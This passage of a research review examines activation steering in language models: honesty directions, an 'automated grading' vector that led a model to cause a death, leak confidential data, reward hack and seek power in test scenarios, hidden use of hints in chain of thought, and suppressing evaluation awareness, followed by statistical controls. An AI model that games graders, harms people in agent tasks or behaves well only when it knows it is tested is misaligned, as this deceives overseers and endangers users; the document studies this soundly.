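The direction may also encode whether the model follows an instruction to deceive, which is harder to rule out. Glover raised this concern about directions from models told to lie, and it applies here because the honest and dishonest prompts differ only in that instruction. Results from the study's own scenarios give this explanation some support. Under the deceptive prompt, the model scored 24 out of 100 for honesty. Target steering raised the score to 77 when applied to every token, including the prompt, but only to 42 when applied to the response alone, so about two thirds of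 the gain required changing how the model processed the prompt. The study suggests that steering the prompt weakens the influence of the malicious instruction before the model starts to write.

AuditBench is the best evidence against that explanation, because its models were trained to conceal their behaviour rather than instructed to in the prompt. But the result concerns what a model reveals about itself, and the hidden behaviour may continue unchanged after the investigator discovers it. The direction is therefore useful for an audit, but the result isn't evidence that steering improves behaviour.

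The Among Us test comes closer to measuring conduct, because the outcome is who wins. But an impostor may lose because it tells the truth or because it plays badly. The study attributes the crewmates' wins to honesty on the grounds that its two selective methods cause no measurable loss of capability. In its own tests, however, target steering lowered Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from 82.2% to 65.8%. Mirror steering lowered it by only about three points, so the crewmates' 80% win rate under mirror steering is the more reliable result. On Qwen, target steering lowered accuracy by less than one point and the crewmates still won much more often than without steering, so incompetence is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

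Fine-tuning on the financial data lowered the model's MASK honesty from 56.3% to 46.2% and raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Target steering then raised honesty to 79.4%, well above its original level, but left 24.2% of the answers misaligned. If steering had only reversed the effects of fine-tuning, both measures should have returned to about where they began. It seems more likely that the vector pushes any version of this model, fine-tuned or not, towards honest answers under pressure. The study concludes that fine-tuning did not rotate the honesty direction. The old direction still works on the fine-tuned model, but a new direction computed from that model could point elsewhere.

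The study compares steering only with no steering and does not report results for random directions, so some of each gain could come from perturbing the model in any direction. It is also unclear whether the direction encodes honesty or a general readiness to disclose information. A tester could distinguish the two by giving the model a secret it should keep, such as another customer's password. An honest model can openly decline to reveal the password, while a model that is only more ready to disclose information would leak it.

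Honesty directions don't always steer this well. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) computed a dishonesty direction as the difference between group averages. In a pilot, adding this direction to honest models had negligible or inconsistent effects, depending on the architecture, so the paper recalibrated the steering strength.

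### The automated-grading vector

*Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, a forum post from September 2026, describes a mean-difference direction for Qwen3.6-27B derived from a contrast that mentions no trait. The experimenters wrote 270 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same task, such as a simple coding problem, but one adds that a script will verify the answer and the other that a human will evaluate it. The experimenters recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, just before the model begins to reason, and added the resulting vector to every token at layer 36.

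Steering towards automated grading made the model behave worse on several tests. In two scenarios where the model acts as an agent inside a company, it more often chose to cause a man's death or to leak confidential information. In Machiavelli, a set of text adventure games, it sought more power and killed more often. When a vampire charged at the player with a sword in one game, the model steered towards automated grading shot it, reasoning that a shot to the head is usually the safest choice in text adventures. The model steered towards human grading used supernatural charm instead.

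The model also gave more answers it knew to be false on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. It sometimes reasoned that a misconception is often the expected answer on a trivia test. In School of Reward Hacks, where each task comes with a flawed grading rule, steering towards human grading made the model give better answers even though they scored lower. Steering in either direction slightly lowered the model's accuracy on competition mathematics and did not significantly change its success on software tasks, so reduced capability alone does not explain the vector's effects.

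The experimenters take these results as evidence that a model keeps different personas for different contexts. Developers train models on many tasks that a program checks, and a ruthless persona that exploits the check may do well on them. A better-behaved persona may appear in other contexts. The experimenters also consider a simpler account, in which the vector only gives the model information about what will earn a high mark. This would explain terse answers and more reward hacking, but they doubt that it explains the agent scenarios, since there is no obvious reason why a grading script would reward a killing.

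Several of their other results don't fit the idea of a single switch between a good and a bad persona. Steering towards automated grading made the model deceive and manipulate less in Machiavelli and do slightly better in a blackmail scenario. Steering towards human grading made it more sycophantic on three benchmarks. It also cheated more on ImpossibleBench, a coding test with impossible requirements, though it usually explained at length what it had done. The experimenters suggest that these differences arise because a person can be deceived or manipulated, while a script can't. This explanation is based on which behaviour works in each context, so it lends some support to the simpler explanation.

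### Who grades and what is rewarded

A commenter on the post pointed out that the contrast varies both the evaluator and the criterion, since the script checks whether an answer is correct while the human judges how good it is. The commenter separated the two with a two-by-two design on 48 tasks, in which either a machine or a human marks the answer for either correctness or overall quality. This gives an *evaluator direction*, from human to machine, and a *criterion direction*, from quality to correctness.

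The original vector had a cosine of 0.66 with the evaluator direction and 0.76 with the criterion direction. The part of the vector that lies in the plane of the two has 87% of its length, so the label "automated grading" covers only part of what the vector encodes. The commenter also compared it with directions from other contrasts:

| Contrast | Cosine with the original vector |
|---|---|
| Machine or human archives the answer without judging it | 0.54 |
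| Mechanical or warm style | 0.34 |
| Benchmark or real-world task | 0.27 |
| Ruthless or ethical assistant | 0.02 |
| Exploiting loopholes or cooperating | 0.01 |
| Automated grading mentioned or not | 0.00 |

The vector changes how ruthlessly the model acts, but it is almost perpendicular to a direction computed from instructions to be ruthless or ethical. An auditor looking for the cause of the misconduct by measuring overlap with that direction would have missed the vector. The vector would also detect misconduct poorly, because a harmless coding task with an automatic check should score high on it.

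The commenter then steered with each direction after removing its overlap with the other, and with a random vector of the same length as the original. Each cell gives two results, the first from steering towards human grading or quality and the second from steering towards machine grading or correctness. For the random vector, the two signs have no meaning. The reward-hacking gap is larger when the model satisfies the grading rule at the expense of the answer's quality.

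| Vector | Causes a death (strength 0.1) | Leaks information (strength 0.1) | Reward-hacking gap (strength 0.3) | TruthfulQA accuracy (strength 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54% → 88% | 72% → 88% | 5 → 32 | 88.1% → 79.6% |
| Evaluator only | 72% → 72% | 72% → 72% | 8 → 30 | 87.6% → 83.2% |
| Criterion only | 56% → 78% | 50% → 92% | 11 → 16 | 86.3% → 82.5% |
| Random | 66% → 72% | 78% → 62% | 17 → 14 | 85.3% → 85.7% |

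The commenter concluded that harm in the agent scenarios depends on the criterion, while reward hacking, truthfulness and personality depend on the evaluator. The figures support this well for reward hacking, where the evaluator-only vector changed the result by 22 points and the criterion-only vector changed it by 5. The support is weaker for truthfulness, because at this strength the two vectors lowered accuracy by almost the same amount.

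The agent scenario results call for caution because the random vector also changed the leaking rate. Reversing its sign changed the rate by 16 points at a strength of 0.1, as much as reversing the original vector did, and by 46 points at 0.3. The rates are all multiples of 2%, which suggests that each rate comes from about 50 runs, so a difference of 16 points could easily be chance. The evidence is much stronger for the original vector's effect on the rate of causing a death, which was 34 points, compared with 6 for the random vector.

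If the persona interpretation is right, the vector should change the model's character. The commenter tested this by having a model judge answers to ordinary questions. With the original vector at 0.3, the agreeableness score fell from 77 to 62 out of 100 and the power-seeking score rose from 19 to 33. Machiavellianism stayed at 34, although the original post had reported an increase. The evaluator-only vector raised Machiavellianism to 44 and power-seeking to 42. The criterion-only vector lowered them to 27 and 13, but it increased harm in the agent scenarios. The model can therefore answer questions in a less Machiavellian way and still do more damage as an agent. Steering on risk also revealed this kind of gap between expressed character and conduct.

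Nobody in the discussion disputed the decomposition. Another commenter asked whether the harm came from steering towards a machine or away from a human. The experimenters tested this with a direction that contrasts prompts mentioning a human grader with prompts mentioning no grader. Steering towards the human grader reduced harm in the agent scenarios, as before, but steering away from it did not increase harm. They concluded that the harm comes mostly from steering towards a machine. The comparison was less clear on the Machiavelli benchmark.

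The geometry weakens this conclusion. The experimenters computed a matching direction for the automated grader and found that the two directions had similar lengths and a cosine of about 0.8. The original vector is the difference between them. If both lengths are taken as 1, the difference has a length of √(2 − 1.6), or about 0.63, and its cosine with the human-grader direction is only 0.2/0.63, or about 0.32, in absolute value. The human-grader direction therefore mostly encodes something that both kinds of grading statement share, perhaps the presence of any grader, so steering away from it is a weak test of steering away from humans in particular.

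Others in the discussion proposed that the vector makes the model treat a test as a game with no real stakes, or that it reflects a broad contrast between robotic and human character. The experimenters agreed that they should test unrelated contrasts, such as anxious versus relaxed. They also mentioned early results in which a contrast between two machine graders, an AI reward model and a script, influenced some of the same behaviours. If those results hold up, a contrast between humans and machines can't fully explain the vector's effects.

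### Vectors for admitting the use of a hint

Researchers can more easily check whether a model is honest about its reasoning if they supply one of the reasons. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) added hints to multiple-choice questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong option and came from one of four sources, such as a Stanford professor or an unethical insider tip. They examined the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. A model that chooses the hinted option without mentioning the hint has probably left out part of the reason for its answer.

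When a prompt hints at one of the answer options, a single response shows both self-report (whether the model mentions the hint) and behaviour (whether it chooses the hinted option). Nguyen and colleagues computed a mean-difference direction from responses that mentioned the hint and those that did not, then added it to the model's activations while it reasoned.

Steering reliably increased mentions of the hint only in Gemma-3 12B, the largest of the three models tested. With the professor's hint, mentions rose by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on BBH (reasoning puzzles) and 6 on GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The rate at which the model chose the hinted option hardly changed. On MMLU, it rose from 32% to 35%, while the share of those answers that didn't mention the hint fell from 31% to 5%. This is the desired result, because the steering was meant to change what the model reported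 and not which answers it chose.

It is less clear that the direction encodes faithfulness, meaning an accurate account of what produced the answer. The MMLU figures imply that the model followed the hint and mentioned it in about 22% of all responses before steering and 33% afterwards. But the share of all responses that mentioned the hint rose from 62% to 89%, so more than half of the increase came from responses that did not choose the hinted option. Some of these may accurately report that the model considered the hint and rejected it, while others may mention a hint that had no influence. Nguyen and colleagues consider the second possibility for GPQA, where mentions rose but hidden use of the hint barely fell. A direction that only makes the model mention the hint would explain most of these results equally well.

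In their experiments, the angle between two vectors was also a poor guide to the vectors' effects. A vector computed from BBH increased mentions on MMLU, although its cosine with the MMLU vector was only 0.04. They also built vectors by gradient descent, adjusting each one until the model became likely to write a chosen sentence. These worked about as well as the mean-difference vectors, but on GPQA the cosines between the two kinds never exceeded 0.04 in absolute value. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from different question sets had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 with one another but no reliable effect on behaviour.

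Part of this may come from the choice of layers. Nguyen and colleagues chose each layer by how well a classifier could detect mentions there. All the classifiers fitted their training data perfectly, which is a sign of overfitting. The BBH vector came from layer 3 and the MMLU vector from layer 10, and the layers in between may turn one into something like the other. The vectors built by gradient descent are better evidence, because they were compared within a single layer. A single language model also judged every response, and nobody checked its judgments against human ones.

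### Directions in developers' assessments

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses contrastive directions in its alignment assessments, mainly to deal with evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test might behave well only because of it, so a good result would be weak evidence of how the model behaves in use.

According to Hua, Anthropic's researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more evaluation-aware later in its training. Before its release, they steered it with features from sparse autoencoders and with directions from contrastive pairs, such as a statement that the following text is a fictional scenario and a statement that it is a real one. This made the model less likely to remark that it was being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the model's capabilities and safety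 tests, also includes evaluation awareness in its alignment assessment (Anthropic, 2026).

According to that card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppressing the representations of evaluation awareness modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful system prompts and with misuse, and had limited effects on other evaluations. Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.7 with the same contrastive vectors and reported that the effect on deception and important omissions was slightly larger than in earlier models but still modest.

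These assessments use the direction to change the conditions of a test and then score what the model does, rather than treating the direction as a measure of alignment. A misleading projection therefore doesn't directly affect the score, but the conclusion still depends on whether steering removes the model's awareness of being tested or only its remarks about it. thezvi reports that steering Opus 4.6 reduced the awareness the model expressed but may not have affected unspoken awareness much. If the awareness remained, good behaviour under steering would not show that the model behaves well when it believes the situation is real.

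Anthropic gives two interpretations of the increase in misuse. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in realistic conditions than it appears in ordinary tests. Or considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also consider this in real use and the ordinary tests would be accurate. Researchers could distinguish between these interpretations by comparing the steered model's behaviour with the unsteered model's on real requests, or on tests realistic enough that the model shows no sign of recognising them.

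The change could also come from some other effect of the vector. According to the news site gentic.news, a team of researchers repeated the Opus 4.6 procedure with the same contrastive pairs and added numerous control vectors. Such controls can show whether a vector that suppresses evaluation awareness has an effect that other vectors of similar strength don't have. They can't show which of Anthropic's two interpretations is right, because both assume the vector works as intended.

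## Control experiments on steering: specificity and reliability

The difference between a control vector and the vector under test determines what the control can show. Suppose a vector named after honesty makes a model's answers more honest. The name is justified only if honesty is the part of the vector that produces the effect. Adding any vector of the same size might have had the same effect. The honest answers in the contrast set might all have begun with the same word, and the vector might make the model say that word. The effect may appear only on the kind of question used to build the vector, or it may come with so many other changes that honesty describes only a small part of what the vector does. A vector can pass a control for one of these possibilities and fail a control for another.

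### Random directions

The usual control is a set of random vectors of the same length as the tested vector. If the tested vector changes the score more than they do, its length alone doesn't explain the effect. But random vectors are almost perpendicular to the tested vector and to nearly every other direction the model uses, so this result shows only that the tested vector contains something that affects the answers. A vector that made the model choose "B" or say "No" would also pass this control, as would one that changed only how the model describes itself.

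A random vector will usually disturb the model less than a tested vector of the same length, and the tested vector could have a larger effect on behaviour for that reason alone.

The number of random directions matters too. In an experiment on an OLMo model, *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) used a single random direction as the control, which shifted the outcome by 6.6 percentage points at a strength of 16 and by 7.8 at 32. The tested directions had much larger effects, but researchers can't tell from one random direction how much random directions vary. If they rank a vector against *n* random ones, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/(*n* + 1), or about 0.11 with eight.

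### Matching the disturbance

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, built a stricter test. Like Sadeghi and Becker, they matched vectors by how much each one disturbs unrelated text. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one next-token prediction, let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the unsteered model gives to token *x*, and *q*(*x*) the probability that the steered model gives to it. Then

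KL = Σₓ *p*(*x*) log(*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*))

The KL divergence between the unsteered and steered models' predictions is zero if steering changes nothing, and it grows as the predictions diverge. If the unsteered model divides its probability evenly between two tokens and steering changes the split to 71% and 29%, the KL divergence is 0.1.

For each vector, Luo and colleagues searched for a strength that produced a divergence between 0.09 and 0.11 on neutral prompts. They did not use the behaviour scores in this search, so they could not favour the tested vector by tuning its strength.

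The tested vector was a contrastive activation addition vector against sycophancy, added at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. On 128 forced-choice items, it raised the log-odds of the non-sycophantic answer by 4.23 on average. The controls were 320 directions from each of three families: random directions from the whole activation space, random combinations of the activations' top eight principal components, and sign-randomised directions. Each sign-randomised direction was the average of the pair differences used to derive the tested vector, after each difference was reversed with a probability of one half.

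| Family | Effect at the 95th percentile | Draws that beat the tested vector | Standard deviation of cosines with the tested vector | Draws with a cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Principal components | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.34 | 8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.58 | 25% |

Luo and colleagues set a threshold of *p* < 0.01 in advance, with a correction for three comparisons. None of the random or principal-component draws beat the tested vector, so the corrected *p*-value for each of those families was 3/321, or 0.009. Four sign-randomised draws did beat it, which gives a corrected *p*-value of 5/321, or 0.016, so the vector failed the test against that family.

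The random directions raised the score by 1.12 on average, 26% of the tested vector's effect. Part of that effect may therefore come from disturbing the model in any direction and have nothing to do with sycophancy.

### Near copies among the controls

The sign-randomised control keeps the same texts and calculation and scrambles only the labels, but some of the original direction usually remains. Suppose four pairs have the differences (2, 1), (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, −1), which average to (2, 0). Reversing the last pair changes the average to (1, 0.5). This vector is shorter, but scaling it up to match the disturbance compensates for that, and its cosine with the original is 0.89. Five of the 16 possible sign patterns give a cosine of 0.89 or more.

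Adding pairs does not solve the problem. With 100 pairs, the plus and minus signs typically differ in number by about ten, which leaves a tenth of what the differences share. The rest of the average also shrinks to about a tenth of its size, so scaling the vector back up restores both. Luo and colleagues show that the standard deviation of the cosines is roughly

*A* = rms(*dᵢ* · *u*) / rms(|*dᵢ*|)

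where *dᵢ* is the difference for pair *i*, *u* is the unit mean-difference direction and rms is the root mean square over pairs. The number of pairs does not appear. In the four-pair example, *A* is 2/√5, or 0.89. For the sycophancy vector it was 0.61, close to the measured 0.58. They also simulated sign randomisation for 21 combinations of contrast set, model and layer, all from two related series of Qwen models, and the standard deviation never fell below 0.44.

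All four draws that beat the sycophancy vector had cosine similarities between 0.80 and 0.93 with it, so they were close to copies of it and not independent controls.

The *p*-value can still be valid. It is only the probability that this procedure would produce an effect at least as large if it made no difference which text in each pair counted as positive. That probability is 1.6% whatever the cosines are, provided that the texts in each pair would be interchangeable in that case. But a vector that fails to beat these controls may still be specific to its trait, because some of the controls contain the same direction. If every pair had exactly the same difference, about half the controls would be copies of the tested vector, and no vector could pass.

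Luo and colleagues also pooled all 960 draws to see how a direction's effect depends on its cosine with the tested vector. Directions with a cosine of about 0.3 had 73% of the tested vector's effect, and those with a cosine of about 0.5 had 85%. A cosine of 0.3 is an angle of 73 degrees, so quite different directions can steer nearly as well. Reversing the tested vector changed its effect from 4.23 to −3.90, so the direction clearly matters, but an effect of this size isn't unique to this vector. These figures cover one behaviour at one layer, and the pooled families differ in more than their cosines.

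### Vectors that passed

The full test also compares the vectors on the items where they work worst. The sycophancy vector failed this part against all three families. Its seventh-lowest effect was −1.5, so at least seven of the 128 items moved clearly the wrong way. Luo and colleagues warn that they don't know how often a vector that deserved to pass this part would do so.

Failing the test means little if no vector can pass it, so they also ran it on two other vectors, one for continuing English text in French and one against toxic text. They used Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with 999 draws in each family. The language vector passed both parts of the test in both models, and the toxicity vector passed only in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

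However, these positive controls used a different form of sign randomisation, which reversed exactly eight pairs in each block of 16. In the four-pair example, reversing exactly two pairs removes everything the differences share, so a balanced design should produce fewer near copies. The passes therefore show that a vector can beat the balanced controls, but not that any vector could beat the version that the sycophancy vector failed. None of the three results remained a pass in a sensitivity analysis with a factor of 1.10, which normally means letting the odds of each sign depart from even by up to 10%.

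In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) ran similar controls on a much wider range of vectors, with 109 steering settings covering seven behaviours in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On average, steering moved the probability of the target answer 12.4 percentage points in the intended direction. Random vectors of equal length, sign-randomised vectors and random vectors matched on KL divergence all had average effects near zero.

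The average effect of the sign-randomised vectors is a weak comparison. Each vector is as likely to be drawn as its exact reverse, so their effects tend to cancel in the average even if individual vectors steer strongly. Comparing the tested vector with the strongest controls would be better, but Raj drew only 20 controls of each kind per setting and treats that comparison as descriptive.

### Shortcuts that pass these controls

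Sign randomisation scrambles everything correlated with the labels, including shortcuts, so a vector can beat all three families because of a shortcut. Luo and colleagues found signs of this when they tested whether their vectors correct mistakes or just contradict the user. For each of 64 facts, they wrote one prompt in which the user is wrong and one in which the user is right. A vector that corrects mistakes should help on the first prompt and do no harm on the second.

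Luo and colleagues scored two models in two ways. In all four cases, the vector raised the score for the correct answer when the user was wrong, which is the result sycophancy studies normally report. In three of the four, it lowered that score when the user was right. They consider this consistent with the vector making the models oppose the user in general. The contrast set may explain this, because its positive answers began with "No" and its negative answers with "Yes".

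Human ratings of the models' free-text answers differed from the scores. In DeepSeek, the vector raised the share of factually correct answers to mistaken users by 17 percentage points and did not lower it for users who were right. In Qwen, which had produced the only good result on the scores, the share for mistaken users rose by less than two points. Nearly all the answers reached the 64-token limit, so the ratings are weak evidence about longer replies.

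A steering vector can also encode an answer's letter instead of its meaning. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested this with NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviour as taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. They computed vectors from texts in which A stood for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, then reassigned the letters while keeping the vectors fixed. If A now stands for "expected", the vector for "expected" should favour A if it encodes the meaning, but C if it encodes the letter.

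With the original letters, steering changed the log-likelihood margin between the two answers by 4.63. Across the five other letter assignments, steering shifted the margin towards the original letter by 3.0 to 4.1, but towards the intended meaning by only −1.0 to 2.2. Gao and colleagues had already subtracted the effects of random directions of equal length, so a random-direction control would not have revealed that steering favoured the original letter more than the intended meaning.

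The vectors did follow meaning on Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of moral judgements. Gao and colleagues steered at middle layers on that dataset, but about three quarters of the way through the models on NormBank. The letter effect appears mainly at later layers, so the choice of layer may explain why the results differ.

Self-description can correlate with the labels, just as "No" or the letter C can, so a vector that changes only self-description can outperform random, KL-matched and sign-randomised controls. Researchers have to score conduct to find out whether the vector changes it.

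### Agreement and separability

A vector can also work well on average and still push many individual answers the wrong way, as Tan and colleagues reported in 2024. According to Braun, they tested contrastive activation addition on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen-14B-Chat with multiple-choice questions about model behaviour. Steering shifted the answers to a substantial share of the questions against the intended direction, partly because the models were biased towards particular answer tokens, such as "A" over "B", even when the training data were balanced. Behaviours that were hard to steer in one model tended to be hard to steer in the other, which suggests that the difficulty comes more from the datasets than from the models. The vectors also had smaller effects when the test prompts contained added instructions.

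Braun looked for properties of the contrast set that predict which behaviours researchers can steer reliably. One property is agreement, the cosine between a pair's difference and the steering vector, averaged over pairs. If the differences are (2, 1) and (2, −1), the steering vector is their average, (2, 0), and each difference has a cosine of 0.89 with it. If they are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the steering vector is (1, 0) and the cosines are only 0.32, so it describes neither pair well. Another property is separability, the distance between the group averages along the steering vector, measured in standard deviations.

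Among the 36 behaviours, steering was more reliable for those with higher agreement and separability. Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

High agreement between pairs may come from a shortcut they share. High agreement also makes the ordinary sign-randomised control less useful. When the pair differences have similar lengths, *A* is close to their agreement, so the vectors that should steer most reliably also have the most near copies of themselves among their controls. A balanced design would be a better control for these vectors.

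Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the separation of the two groups and the average trait score under steering, across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. Their result may not contradict Braun's, because they describe separation once as a distance between activations and once as a gap in trait scores, and neither definition accounts for the spread within each group. They also scored free text, whereas Braun scored multiple-choice answers.

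Results can differ considerably between free text and multiple choice. Raj found that the average effect on multiple-choice questions was 12.5 percentage points for the questions used for tuning and 12.4 for new questions of the same kind. He then applied the vectors for three behaviours to open-ended prompts, and a language model judge rated the behaviour in each response from 0 to 4.

| Behaviour | Steered against | Unsteered | Steered towards |
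|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy rose when Raj steered towards it and fell when he steered away. Hallucination rose in both cases, as one would expect if the vector were damaging the model's answers. Raj used 24 prompts per behaviour and did not check the judge against human ratings, so the small differences in the refusal row may be noise.

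### How much else a vector changes

Bas and Novak tested 50 behaviours in five categories. They compared a steered model's responses with those of the same model instructed to role-play the behaviour, and a language model judge scored the responses from 0 to 100.

| Category | Steering | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
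| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

They suggest that steering can strengthen dispositions the model already has but can't supply facts, such as the details of Marie Curie's life. The ranking should be treated with caution because character types reached higher peaks than personality traits when they varied the steering strength. A high score from a judge also doesn't show that the model would act on the trait.

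Steering also made responses less relevant to the question. Their relevance averaged 44 out of 100, compared with 79 and 82 for the prompted models, so the vector's effect was not limited to the trait it is named after.

Ong and colleagues measured such side effects by steering each of three models with vectors for about 50 behaviours, one at a time, and having a language model judge score the responses on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and measured behaviours showed a significant side effect, which is roughly 22 to 33 per vector. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 4. Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the side effects. A vector could therefore pass a random-direction control and have many side effects.

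A single pattern, whether the model elaborates or keeps its answers short, accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects. Many vectors with different names therefore have partly the same effect. Response length explained at most 19% of the side effects, so the pattern is not just longer answers.

The cosine between two vectors is a poor predictor of these side effects. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine is the same whichever of the two vectors is used for steering, so it can't predict opposite effects. The raw cosine explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects. Vectors with a higher cosine with the refusal direction did not increase refusal more, so a low cosine does not show that a vector has no effect on refusal. Raj also found that the cosine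 between two vectors was only weakly related to the direction of their side effects and almost unrelated to their size.

Ong and colleagues therefore tried to forecast side effects from unsteered text. They trained a linear map *W* to predict activations a few layers after the point of injection, and a probe *rⱼ* to recognise each behaviour *j* in those later activations. The forecast for a steering vector *vᵢ* is (*Wvᵢ*) · *rⱼ*. For the tenth of side effects it ranked strongest, the method predicted the direction of change correctly in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The average sensitivity of each measured behaviour predicted the largest effects better than the method did.

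The forecast is useful for deciding what to test, but it gets the sign wrong in a quarter of the strongest cases, which is too often for it to replace testing. The measurements also depend heavily on the judge. A second language model agreed closely with the judge, but human raters reproduced the judge's ordering on only four of 15 behaviours.

Limiting the known side effects of steering does not prevent others. Raj chose steering strengths that should lower scores on three general benchmarks by at most three percentage points. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that he had not used to choose the strengths, accuracy fell by 10 points on average. The GSM8K test had only 64 questions, and the fall was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 settings. Siu and colleagues found that the success and side effects of steering both depended on the combination of method, model and behaviour,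 so researchers need to repeat these tests for each new combination.

### Asking before steering

Zeng and colleagues estimate that a complete sweep over layers and strengths takes about 13 hours per trait on one graphics processor. They propose a faster first screen based on direct elicitation. Researchers ask the unsteered model 20 to 40 questions and have a judge score the trait in its answers. If the average score is at least 70 out of 100, the trait is already present and researchers can postpone the sweep. If the model refuses to produce any examples of the trait, the standard method can't extract a vector. Otherwise the trait is worth steering.

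The screen gave the same label as the full sweep for 92.5% of traits in Qwen3-8B and 88.5% in gpt-oss-20b. Part of this agreement is guaranteed, because the full procedure also labels traits using the cutoff of 70, and a trait that already scores 95 can't rise by ten points under steering. The screen missed no traits that respond to steering in one model and one borderline case in the other.

Zeng and colleagues say that once researchers have a vector, its geometry can serve as a complementary signal to this screen. It would be too weak as confirmation because cosines predict side effects poorly. They acknowledge that they ran no random-direction, shuffled-label or systematic reversal controls. Their label "steerable" therefore means that the text changed under a vector, but the change may not be specific to the trait.

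### A table of checks

The table starts with checks that need little compute and ends with those that need new tasks or large sets of responses. It includes two checks described earlier: removing shortcut directions and measuring the correlation within a single condition.

| Check | What it rules out | Cost | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct elicitation | Steering towards a trait the model already shows | 20 to 40 prompts per trait | What a direction encodes |
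| Agreement and separability | Pairs too inconsistent for one direction to describe | Arithmetic on stored activations | Whether the pairs agree on the trait or on a shortcut |
| Reversed vector | An effect that is the same for either sign | One more run | Which part of the vector produces the effect |
| Random directions of equal length | An effect that any push of that length would have | One run per direction, preferably hundreds | Whether the vector wins by disturbing the model more, or by a shortcut |
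| Random directions matched on KL divergence | An effect of general disturbance | A search for the right strength for each direction, then a run | Whether the vector works through a shortcut |
| Sign-randomised directions | An effect that arbitrary labels would often produce | Hundreds of runs, plus a report of the cosines | Whether the vector differs from close relatives, or works through a shortcut that goes with the labels |
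| Reassigned answer letters | A preference for a letter or position | A rerun for each assignment | What happens outside multiple choice |
| Mirrored prompts | General agreement with the user or opposition to them | A second version of every item | Other shortcuts |
| Removal of shortcut directions | The shortcuts that researchers have listed | A contrast set for each shortcut | Shortcuts that nobody listed |
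| Correlation within one condition | A projection that only tells prompts apart | Many scored responses per prompt | Whether the direction causes the behaviour |
| New questions and free text | An effect limited to the tuning data or the answer format | New prompts and a judge checked against people | What the model does when it acts |
| Side-effect tests | A vector that changes much more than its name suggests | About 128,000 responses per model for 67 behaviours | Changes in behaviours outside the set |
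| Self-report and behaviour under the same vector | A direction that changes only self-description | A task with a score that does not depend on self-report | Whether the effect carries over to other tasks |
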